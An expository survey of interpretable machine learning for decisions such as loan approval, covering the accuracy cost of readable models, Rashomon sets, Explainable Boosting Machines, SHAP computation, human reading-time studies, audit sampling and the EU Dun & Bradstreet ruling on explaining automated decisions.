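Contesting a decision may require much less understanding. An applicant who sees that the lender deducts points for being a woman has grounds for a complaint, even if she can't calculate her own score. John-Mathews planned to test this with 400 more people and a simulated algorithm that refuses an applicant because of her sex. A points system would include a line for sex, but counterfactuals like those in the first study would omit it because they covered only the amount and duration of the loan.

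## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

A lender that prints its whole formula on a letter has to keep the formula short, and a longer one might predict repayment better. Many people in machine learning assume that interpretable models lose some accuracy in this way. The US defence research agency DARPA's 2016 announcement of a programme on explainable AI included a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes, and she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wrote that when the features are already meaningful, like age or the number of open loans, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks or boosted trees (ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones).

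Her claim is mainly about tabular data, which comes in rows and named columns. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* likewise says that the trade-off need not arise for tables, unlike for images or text, and the question takes a different form for language models.

The trade-off holds by definition on the lender's past data. The best formula with up to ten features fits that data at least as well as the best formula with up to two, because the candidates with up to ten features include every formula with up to two. But the lender cares about future applicants, and the longer formula may have fitted chance patterns in the old data. The dispute is therefore about how much worse the short formula does on new cases.

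Rudin's own method puts a price on length. It looks for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where size might be the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also argued that interpretability can raise accuracy. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these helped much more than changing the algorithm. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. This is a good reason to fit a readable model while developing a system, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since boosted trees would presumably have benefited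 from the cleaner data too.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's best-known example is a comparison with the secret COMPAS risk score. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list of if-then rules that minimised the sum above on data from Broward County, Florida. It took less than a minute and found three rules:

| If the defendant is | then predict |
|---|---|
| a man aged 18 to 20 | arrest within two years |
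| otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| otherwise, someone with more than three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| anyone else | no arrest |

COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data.

People often read too much into this result. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is not the same as matching a modern machine-learning model. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine-learning tools predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones, however the researchers defined it. If every method does about equally well, the recorded facts probably contain little information about who will be arrested. Interpretable models might not match other methods on problems where the data contain more information about the outcome.

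The long questionnaire has a further cost that a test on clean data would miss. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error among 130 factors is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

With three inputs it is about 3%, though a mistake in one of three will usually matter more than a mistake in one of 130.

In a second example, the organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition run with the company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data as black boxes, and an additive model she had helped to build won a prize.

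### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's general argument is about how many good models a dataset allows. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime in different ways. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

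$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model in $F$ with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss one is willing to accept. If the best model misclassifies 20% of applicants and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in $F$ that misclassifies at most 21%.

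Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked when such a set must contain a simple model. Suppose a share $r$ of all the models in a large class are good, and $m$ of the models in the class are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one of them is good is roughly

$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

With 500 simple models and $r$ = 1%, the chance that at least one of them is among the good models is 99.3%. With $r$ = 0.01%, it is only about 5%. So the more good models there are, the more likely it is that a simple one is among them.

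Semenova and colleagues admit that this set-up is artificial, because simple models are not a random sample of complicated ones. A second argument replaces chance with distance. Suppose that some simple model $g$ gives outputs within a distance $\delta$ of the best model's outputs. Suppose also that the loss is smooth, so that changing a model's outputs by $\delta$ changes its loss by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. Then

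$$\hat{L}(g) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + K\delta$$

and $g$ is in the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \varepsilon$. If every model in the set has a simple neighbour like this, a larger set generally contains more simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a simple neighbour exists. "Simple" here means only that a model comes from a smaller or less flexible class, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. The grid of cells that Rao used to approximate smooth functions is simple in this sense. But Semenova and colleagues cite a result that the guaranteed bound on a fixed grid's error shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ cells and $d$ features. With ten features, halving the bound takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many cells. A tree with that many leaves might be close to the best model and still be useless as an explanation. Semenova and colleagues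 also say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

They suggest instead running several standard algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, and comparing the results, which takes little computation. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worth the extra computation. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which shares its title with Molnar's textbook, calls this a rule of thumb and describes the link between similar performance and a large Rashomon set as a correlation.

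There is also some evidence that extra complexity soon stops reducing error. On all 52 public datasets that Semenova and colleagues tried, the training error of the best model fell as they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials, and then levelled off. A different kind of model, such as a large ensemble, might still have reached a lower error.

When the Rashomon set is large, the reason for a decision can depend on which model the lender chose. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. The refused applicant can see from the formula why this lender refused her, but under an equally accurate formula she might have been approved, or refused for a different reason. Such differences between equally accurate models explain the unstable feature rankings that Caraker and colleagues found.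 A large set also lets the lender choose a model that is short, or that doesn't use race, and lose almost no accuracy.

### One curve per feature

Rule lists and point scores are very short. An additive model is longer but more flexible, and most of the current case for interpretable models on tabular data depends on it. It has the form

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually the logarithm of the odds. The insurer's score from earlier, which falls until age 50 and then rises, would be badly wrong as a straight line but needs only one curve here.

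The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is an additive model developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes how it learns a curve for each feature. It starts with a rough prediction and fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only the first feature. It adds that tree's output to the prediction, fits another small tree to the remaining errors using only the second feature, and continues through all the features many times. Each feature may end up with hundreds of trees, but they all take only that feature as input, so their sum is one curve that the software can store as a table. The EBM repeats this process on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves.

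To make a prediction, the EBM looks up one number per feature and adds them. A chart of the curves therefore shows the actual computation, and the numbers for one applicant are the exact terms of her score.

Curves alone can't represent every pattern. Suppose people with high incomes repay large loans but not small ones, and people with low incomes repay small loans but not large ones. The curves assign $a_H$ and $a_L$ to high and low income, and $b_L$ and $b_S$ to large and small loans. The two groups that repay then score $a_H + b_L$ and $a_L + b_S$, and the two that default score $a_H + b_S$ and $a_L + b_L$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the repaying groups can't both score above the threshold while the defaulting groups both score below it.

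The EBM deals with this by adding terms $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for pairs of features that it detects automatically. In the example, one pair term is enough to get all four groups right. Each pair term is a two-way table, which the software can draw as a heat map.

With pair terms, a single curve no longer shows the whole effect of a feature. If the lender's model has a pair term for employment and loans, the value of another year of employment depends on how many loans the applicant has, so the applicant has to read the curve and the table together. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, so a readable model can include only a few. The same model can also be written in more than one way. For example, one can subtract two points from the employment curve for everyone with over ten years in work and add them back in the table, which changes the curve but leaves every score the same. The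 software can also include terms that combine three features, but it leaves them out of its overall charts.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reproduces a comparison from the EBM's own documentation. The comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | EBM |
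|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats the black boxes on all three datasets. Its lead over XGBoost on heart disease is probably misleading, because XGBoost also lost to logistic regression there, which suggests it wasn't tuned for such a small dataset. In the 2025 paper, a retrained EBM scored 0.887 on heart disease, so retraining changed the score by more than the EBM's lead over logistic regression. Curves clearly outperform straight lines only on the income data, by about 0.02.

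The paper also gives an example of the Rashomon effect. In the original EBM for income, sex was the fourth most important feature. After the researchers chose settings that penalised differences between the predictions for men and women, sex dropped to tenth and its importance score fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUROC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. The two models would give a reader quite different ideas of how much sex matters, though other features may have taken over part of its role.

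### Making the comparison fair

Rudin questioned whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Differences in tuning matter as much as differences in age, because a researcher who tries 50 settings for a favourite method and uses the defaults for its rivals will usually find that the favourite performs better.

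Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tried to avoid these problems. They compared 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting amounts and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real datasets. Each method got at most 50 tuning trials per setting and 6,000 seconds in total, on a single processor core. They also limited decision trees to six levels of questions, because deeper trees can have thousands of nodes. Without such a limit, a tree can beat other methods on accuracy by growing too large to read, and the comparison no longer measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model readable.

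The results depended on the type of prediction. For amounts, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best. Two other methods that can fit curves came next, and plain linear models did worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was slightly ahead, but most of the other methods scored too similarly to rank reliably. This may be partly because a yes-or-no model only has to put people on the correct side of a threshold. The insurer could use a crude score to refuse most of the drivers it should refuse, but it would need the curve to set each driver's premium.

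All 16 methods in the benchmark count as interpretable, so it shows how much accuracy one loses by choosing a very simple model over a more flexible readable one, but not by giving up black boxes altogether. The methods also aren't equally readable. A tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves, while an EBM for 100 features has 100 curves even before adding interactions between pairs of features. Billa and colleagues say they know of no objective way to compare readability across such different models, and they compare size only within a model family. They also found that methods that search for small models take considerably longer to train.

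*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) held size fixed across methods, allowing each model between 5 and 30 rules. It compared rules extracted from boosted trees with small tree-based models built by other algorithms, and the extracted rules were consistently more accurate on the four datasets shown. If the lender then uses those rules to make its decisions, they are its model and not a surrogate. So a poor result for an interpretable model may only mean that the algorithm missed a better one of the same size. This evidence calls for some caution because the winning method was the paper's own, and Billa and colleagues warn that papers introducing a method tend to favour it.

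RuleFit, an older method, also takes rules from an ensemble, but it gives each rule a weight and adds them up. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) points out that when there are many rules, a reader can follow each one and still lose track of the weighted sum.

Many reported gaps are also too small to distinguish from chance with the amount of test data used. If a model classifies about 80% of 1,000 test cases correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead on one such dataset could easily be luck. Comparing two models case by case, or over many datasets, is more reliable.

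### Reading a tabular foundation model

Black-box models have improved since Rudin wrote. One example is the tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained on a huge number of synthetic datasets. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new outcome in one pass, without training on that table. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes one such model, TabPFN-2.5, as matching complex ensembles tuned for four hours.

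They modified another one, TabICL, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for past cases that the network places closer to the new one. If a loan applicant's three closest cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first borrower repaid, her predicted chance of repaying is 50%. The lender can show her those three cases as the actual basis for the prediction.

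In practice, the weight is usually spread over far more cases. To measure the spread, Miftachov and colleagues use the perplexity of the weights,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Big)$$

which is 5 when five cases have equal weight and the rest have none. They tested several versions on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Version | Average accuracy | Effective share of past cases behind a prediction |
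|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaged over 32 variants of the input | 83.33% | |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% | |
| Retrained, with an ordinary final layer | 82.91% | |
| Weighted average, weight falling with distance | 82.87% | 29% |
| Nearest cases only, number chosen for accuracy | 82.79% | 12% |
| Five nearest cases | 81.28% | 0.3% |

Replacing the ordinary final layer with a weighted average lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Most of the 0.46-point drop from the first version to the weighted average came from giving up the 32 variants and from retraining. But with 1,000 past cases, a prediction based on 29% of them depends on about 290 people, and no applicant will read that many files. An applicant could check the version with five cases, but it is 2.05 points less accurate than the original, which means about 20 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants. Most of that loss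 comes from limiting how much a person has to read.

Even the five cases only partly explain the prediction, because a large network determines which cases count as close. Miftachov and colleagues examined this on a diabetes dataset. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, their method chose cases that were much closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass, two major risk factors. It also classified 116 of the 154 test patients correctly (75.3%), compared with 106 (68.8%) for ordinary nearest neighbours. The similarity makes medical sense here, but the researchers needed a separate analysis after training to find that out. The cases therefore explain only the model's last step, and the earlier steps still need post-hoc explanation.

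Other attempts use a foundation model to produce an interpretable model in one pass. GAMformer, which Miftachov and colleagues describe, produces the curves of an additive model this way. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* does the same for logical rules, and *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) does it for linear models that apply near one case. Once the network has produced the curves or rules, the lender can use them without it, as an ordinary interpretable model. A linear model for one applicant looks like a LIME explanation, but it is faithful if it also makes the prediction.

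The versions whose spread Miftachov and colleagues tuned for accuracy were not significantly worse than TabICL. However, the test compared 14 methods, so average ranks had to differ by 2.68 places to count as significant, and it could miss a small but real loss of accuracy. The version with five cases was not included in that test, and it was significantly less accurate than the nearest-cases version with a tuned number of cases. They also tuned their own method but ran the boosted trees with default settings, so the benchmark is weak evidence against boosted trees.

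Their 14 methods include no EBM, sparse tree or rule list, and Billa and colleagues' 16 include no tabular foundation model, so the two benchmarks can't be combined to show how far the best additive models now trail the best black boxes. The EBM's good results against XGBoost don't show this either, because the best black boxes have since changed. The loss of accuracy is probably small for many yes-or-no decisions based on a few well-chosen features. It is likely to be larger when a model limited to a straight line has to predict an amount, when three or more features interact, or when the explanation has to fit on a page.

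Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. For the loan, the lender would have to report how many more applicants the best short formula misclassifies than the black box does, on the lender's own data and with both models tuned equally.

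## How much work does each kind of explanation take, and who does it?

A lender that wants a readable formula may lose some accuracy, and it also has to put work into finding the formula. The lender's developers build the model, and its computers produce most of the explanations, one for each decision. Applicants and the staff who talk to them read the explanations, and an auditor checks that the model and its explanations are sound.

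### Building a small model

The quick way to train a decision tree is with a greedy algorithm, which picks the question that best separates the outcomes, repeats this within each branch, and never revises earlier choices. This can fail badly. Suppose a lender's high earners repay large loans but not small ones, while its low earners do the opposite. If the four combinations of income and loan size are equally common, neither income nor loan size predicts repayment on its own. A greedy algorithm then has no basis for choosing either question, although the two together would classify everyone correctly.

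An algorithm that guarantees the best tree has to consider questions in combination. For $k$ yes-or-no features and a tree $d$ levels deep, there are up to $(2k)^d$ subproblems (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025, *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*). With 50 features, that is up to a million for three levels and ten billion for five. Fifty features is not many, since one number such as income can turn into dozens of them ("over $30,000?", "over $31,000?").

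Exact algorithms avoid much of this search by calculating bounds. Suppose the algorithm has a tree with 12% error and can show that every tree starting with a particular question has at least 13% error. It can then discard all of those trees without building them. But finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, as Izza and colleagues note, so we can't expect bounds to make every search feasible. According to *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026), two exact methods from 2022 can find optimal trees three levels deep, but going deeper remains computationally hard. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) reports that stopping a common type of exact search early can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one.

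Babbar and colleagues' algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses greedily near the bottom, where each question affects fewer cases. It then tries to improve the lower branches. On bike rental data, with trees up to five levels deep, an exact algorithm took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT took about 10, and a faster variant took about one. The resulting trees were about equally good. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) saves time by considering only promising features, so it can miss one that the best tree needs.

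The gain from this searching is usually modest. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. A lender can't know in advance which kind of dataset it has, but it can find out with a ten-second search.

Points systems are hard to optimise because the points have to be whole numbers. If a lender wants to use 5 of 20 yes-or-no features and give each between −5 and 5 points, excluding zero, there are about 1.6 billion possible systems. Fitting an ordinary formula and rounding its weights is quicker, but rounding can distort the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This makes the first three features count equally and drops the other three. Doubling the weights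 before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions.

FasterRisk tries about 20 such multipliers on each of many candidate formulas and finishes within minutes. RiskSLIM, the leading exact method at the time, hit a 15-minute limit on five of six datasets. On the FICO credit data, it ran out of time on every system with more than one feature.

More recently, Shiina, Ikeda and Takano built scoring systems with four to eight questions in about 10 to 113 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer (*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, 2026). They kept the times this low by training on only 300 cases. Their method compares every positive case with every negative one, and the training data from a bank's marketing campaign contained about 131 million such pairs, compared with about 9,000 in a sample of 300. On the bank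 data, their systems had an average AUROC of 0.634, while a simple method that adds features one at a time and then rounds the weights reached 0.686. Their method had the highest average on the other three datasets.

### What the experts do

Many points systems were built without a solver. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) says that a large fraction of widely used clinical scores came from expert consensus and guidelines rather than optimisation on large datasets. A solver can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the candidate features, the cut-offs and the maximum length of the questionnaire.

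Shiina and colleagues made several such choices. They limited the number of questions, not the number of possible answers, because a clerk who asks for someone's age learns every age band at once. They also removed call length from the bank data. Call length may well be correlated with sales, but the bank can't know it before making the call. A solver could not detect this problem. The developers of a black box also need to catch it, though, so only part of the expert work is extra work that interpretability requires.

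Choosing between equally good models is more clearly extra work. FasterRisk returns a collection of scores so that experts can pick one that fits what they know. Liu and colleagues print two for predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One deducts two points for an oval shape, while the other ignores oval shapes and adds a point for patients aged 45 or older. A radiologist might have good reasons to prefer one of them.

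Computers can now generate these choices faster than people can consider them. Babbar and colleagues cut the time needed to approximate the Rashomon sets of trees for ten resampled versions of the bike data from 14,330 seconds to 194. On a dataset of spam emails, their method returned 1,422 trees, more than anyone will read. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues measured how long an expert takes to choose, though choosing is probably now the larger part of the work.

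### Producing an explanation for each decision

The sum in the loan formula both determines the decision on an application and explains it, so the explanation takes no further computation. Other explanations of interpretable models also take little computation. Computing an abductive explanation of a tree's output takes a fraction of a second, and SHAP values for a linear model with independent features take one subtraction and one multiplication per feature.

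For a black box with 20 features, exact SHAP values require the expected output for each of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 subsets of features. If the lender estimates each expectation by filling in the absent features from 100 background cases, it must run the model about 105 million times. At 100,000 runs a second, that takes 17 minutes for one applicant and 12 days for a thousand.

One way to cut this is to sample the orders in which the features could appear. A single order takes 21 runs if the absent features come from one randomly chosen background case, so 1,000 orders take 21,000 runs. The price is random error. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of $s$ from one sampled order to the next, its average over $n$ orders has a standard error of

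$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $s$ = 4 points, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.4 points, and reducing it to 0.04 takes 10,000 orders. If the lender ran the explanation twice with 100 orders each time, two features whose true values differ by 0.2 points could easily swap ranks. Sampling more orders reduces this error but doesn't fix a badly chosen background.

Kernel SHAP makes better use of each run. In its regression, a subset of $m$ out of $M$ features has the weight

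$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\, m\,(M-m)}$$

which is largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With 20 features, the 20 subsets of one feature and the 20 subsets of nineteen together have about 30% of the total weight, so a program can start with those. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size and found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than sampling orders for the same accuracy. The number can still be large. They used 50,000 samples to explain how a network classified an image of a handwritten digit.

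For boosted trees and random forests, a later algorithm called Tree SHAP avoids sampling subsets. The output of such a model is a sum or average over its trees, so Tree SHAP can explain each tree separately and combine the results in the same way. Within a tree, whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. If the path has six tests, at most $2^6$ = 64 subsets matter for that leaf, instead of a million. Tree SHAP also groups subsets by size, so the work per leaf grows roughly with the square of the depth. A path with 20 tests then takes about 400 steps instead of a million.

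Tree SHAP's results are exact, but only for a particular way of handling absent features. When a split uses an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Another version uses background cases, and the computation it needs grows with their number. Tree SHAP is fast for some of the most common black boxes on tabular data, so computing time is a weak argument against post-hoc explanation of those models. It remains a serious argument for neural networks with many inputs.

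### How long people take to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, timed people as they used sets of rules to answer questions about the meals or medicines that would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had up to ten lines, not counting definitions, and some defined new concepts as combinations of conditions. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

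| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts separately, not inside the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The two effects of new concepts were statistically significant in both settings, while the effect of repeated conditions was not significant in either. Extra lines and longer conclusions had a significant effect in only one setting. The paper's text identifies that setting as meals, but the reported p-values suggest it was medicines.

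Lage and colleagues wrongly expected separate definitions to save time. A lender who defines "stable income" once and then uses the term in several rules may also slow readers down, because they have to look up the definition and come back. However, the gap between six seconds for a concept and one for a line is partly due to the study's design, because participants had to work through every concept to get the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

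None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules took them longer. They had also excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. Refused applicants aren't screened this way, and a long set of rules might well lead them to make more mistakes.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations a model performs to reach an output, such as looking up a value, multiplying or comparing. They asked people to work out a model's yes-or-no output by hand, then to say what the output would be if one input changed. The 930 people in the analysis each did this for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three hidden units.

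| Model | Output right | Changed output right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Many people could do the network's arithmetic step by step when given boxes to fill in, but they did hardly better than chance at predicting what a small change would do. Some spent more than half an hour on the first question. Being able to follow a calculation is therefore a low standard for understanding it, though it's the one a defence lawyer needs to check that a client's risk score is correct.

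People took longer as the number of operations increased for all three models, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the neural networks required that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

The count measures the work for a single case rather than the whole model. In one example, a tree takes 17 operations to reach an answer five levels down and 32 to reach one ten levels down, but doubling a tree's depth can far more than double its number of leaves. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

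A chart of the five largest SHAP values takes about as long to read whether the model has ten features or ten thousand. This saves the reader time, but it doesn't help someone who mistakes the numbers for advice. The reader also doesn't always do the arithmetic for an interpretable model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* points out that when hospital software calculates a score, more varied point values add little to the staff's workload. Simple point values matter most when a doctor has to add them up at the bedside.

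### What an auditor has to check

An auditor can review the loan formula in a few minutes. It uses two facts, neither of which is sex or race, and more open loans always lower the score. These statements hold for every past and future applicant until the lender changes the formula. Liu and colleagues say that data and calculations are easier to check with points systems than with other approaches. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

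With explanations of single decisions, the auditor has to take a sample. If a share $p$ of decisions has some fault, the number of random explanations needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty decision is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a fault that affects 1% of decisions, $n$ is 299, which takes about ten hours to read at two minutes per explanation. The calculation also assumes that the explanation reveals the fault whenever it is present. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs 598 explanations and twenty hours. If the explanation method always hides the fault, no sample is large enough. The auditor therefore also has to validate the method by repeating runs, varying the background and testing it on models whose workings are known.

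An auditor who already knows what to look for can skip the explanations and run the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It takes seconds to switch the recorded sex of 10,000 past applicants and see whether any outputs change. Reading the model is more valuable for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. For instance, one of Shiina and colleagues' systems gives bank clients a point if the last contact came after the 25th of the month. A reader would probably ask why, but few auditors would have thought to test that date.

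The advantage of reading the whole model shrinks as the model grows. The largest tree mentioned earlier has 9,969 nodes. If each question has two answers, the tree has 4,985 leaves, and an auditor who spent a minute on each would need about 83 hours. In practice, the auditor would sample paths, much as one samples SHAP charts. Each path would at least be a true record of what the tree did, so the auditor wouldn't have to validate an explanation method. A program can also search the entire tree for any test on sex, or for a leaf that refuses people with no open loans. But the search would find only what someone thought to look for, while an auditor reading the whole tree might notice other oddities.

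A large additive model is easier to review than a large tree. With 100 features and no pair terms, it has 100 curves, and reviewing them at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. Every curve applies to everyone, whereas a leaf of the tree applies only to the few people who reach it. The number of curves grows in proportion to the number of features, while each extra level of the tree can double the number of leaves. Pair terms and features with no plain meaning weaken this advantage.

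### When the extra work pays off

Shiina and colleagues argue that a few minutes of computation are acceptable because organisations usually train scoring systems offline and rarely update them. The same reasoning applies to expert time. Suppose a readable model takes 80 more hours to build than a black box, saves an auditor 20 hours, and saves a lender's staff one minute for every decision they explain. Staff would make up the remaining 60 hours after 3,600 explanations. A large lender might give that many within weeks, but a hospital using a score for a rare disease might never make up the hours through staff time alone.

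A solver can refit a points system overnight, but experts may have to spend another 80 hours on each new version. A lender that replaces its model every month would then need 3,600 explanations a month to make up for that time. It would do better to keep the questions fixed and change only the points, so that the experts have less to review. If the readable model also misjudges ten more applicants in every thousand, those mistakes could easily cost the lender more than it saves on explanations.

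Trying to find a readable model now takes little work when the features already have plain meanings, because a fast search takes seconds or minutes and the laborious expert review can wait until the result looks accurate enough. The search is harder to justify when experts would first have to create meaningful features from raw data, or when hardly anyone will read the explanations.

Even when an interpretable model saves a lot of work overall, the lender may not get much of the saving. Its developers do the work of building the model, while much of the benefit goes to applicants and outside auditors, who have less to read and can check it more easily. A lender that counts only its own hours may therefore choose the black box, unless someone requires it to give applicants and auditors explanations they can use.

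## What should a person affected by a decision be given?

The European Union and the United States both require lenders to explain refusals, but neither requires them to use an interpretable model. The main EU rule, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and about its significance and likely consequences. The rule applies at least to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People can usually also contest the decision, give their point of view and insist that a human step in.

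Many businesses buy credit scores from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court rejected the defence that such a company only supplies a number and refuses nobody. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, producing a score is itself an automated decision if a business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer or end a contract.

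### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled how much the company has to explain, which the SCHUFA ruling had left open. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

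The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her anything more. It had already told her her score and that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. The company lost in 2019 but still told her nothing more. A court in Vienna then had to decide exactly what the company had to tell her.

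An expert appointed by the Vienna court drew up a list that came close to giving CK the model itself. It included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

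The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is concise or intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are too complicated. In a case like CK's, the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

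This doesn't rule out giving people the model when the model is short. The CJEU objected to *complex* formulas. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits the word "complex" and states that communicating an algorithm is not enough, but the release is not binding. The loan formula has two inputs, so a letter could print it with the applicant's figures filled in. That seems concise and intelligible, though the Court did not consider such a case. In the French loan experiment, people also understood more from a points system than from the kind of counterfactual the Court suggested.

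The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A lender that sends applicants a surrogate model's rule has arguably not explained its own procedure. In CK's case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The CJEU held that if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual one.

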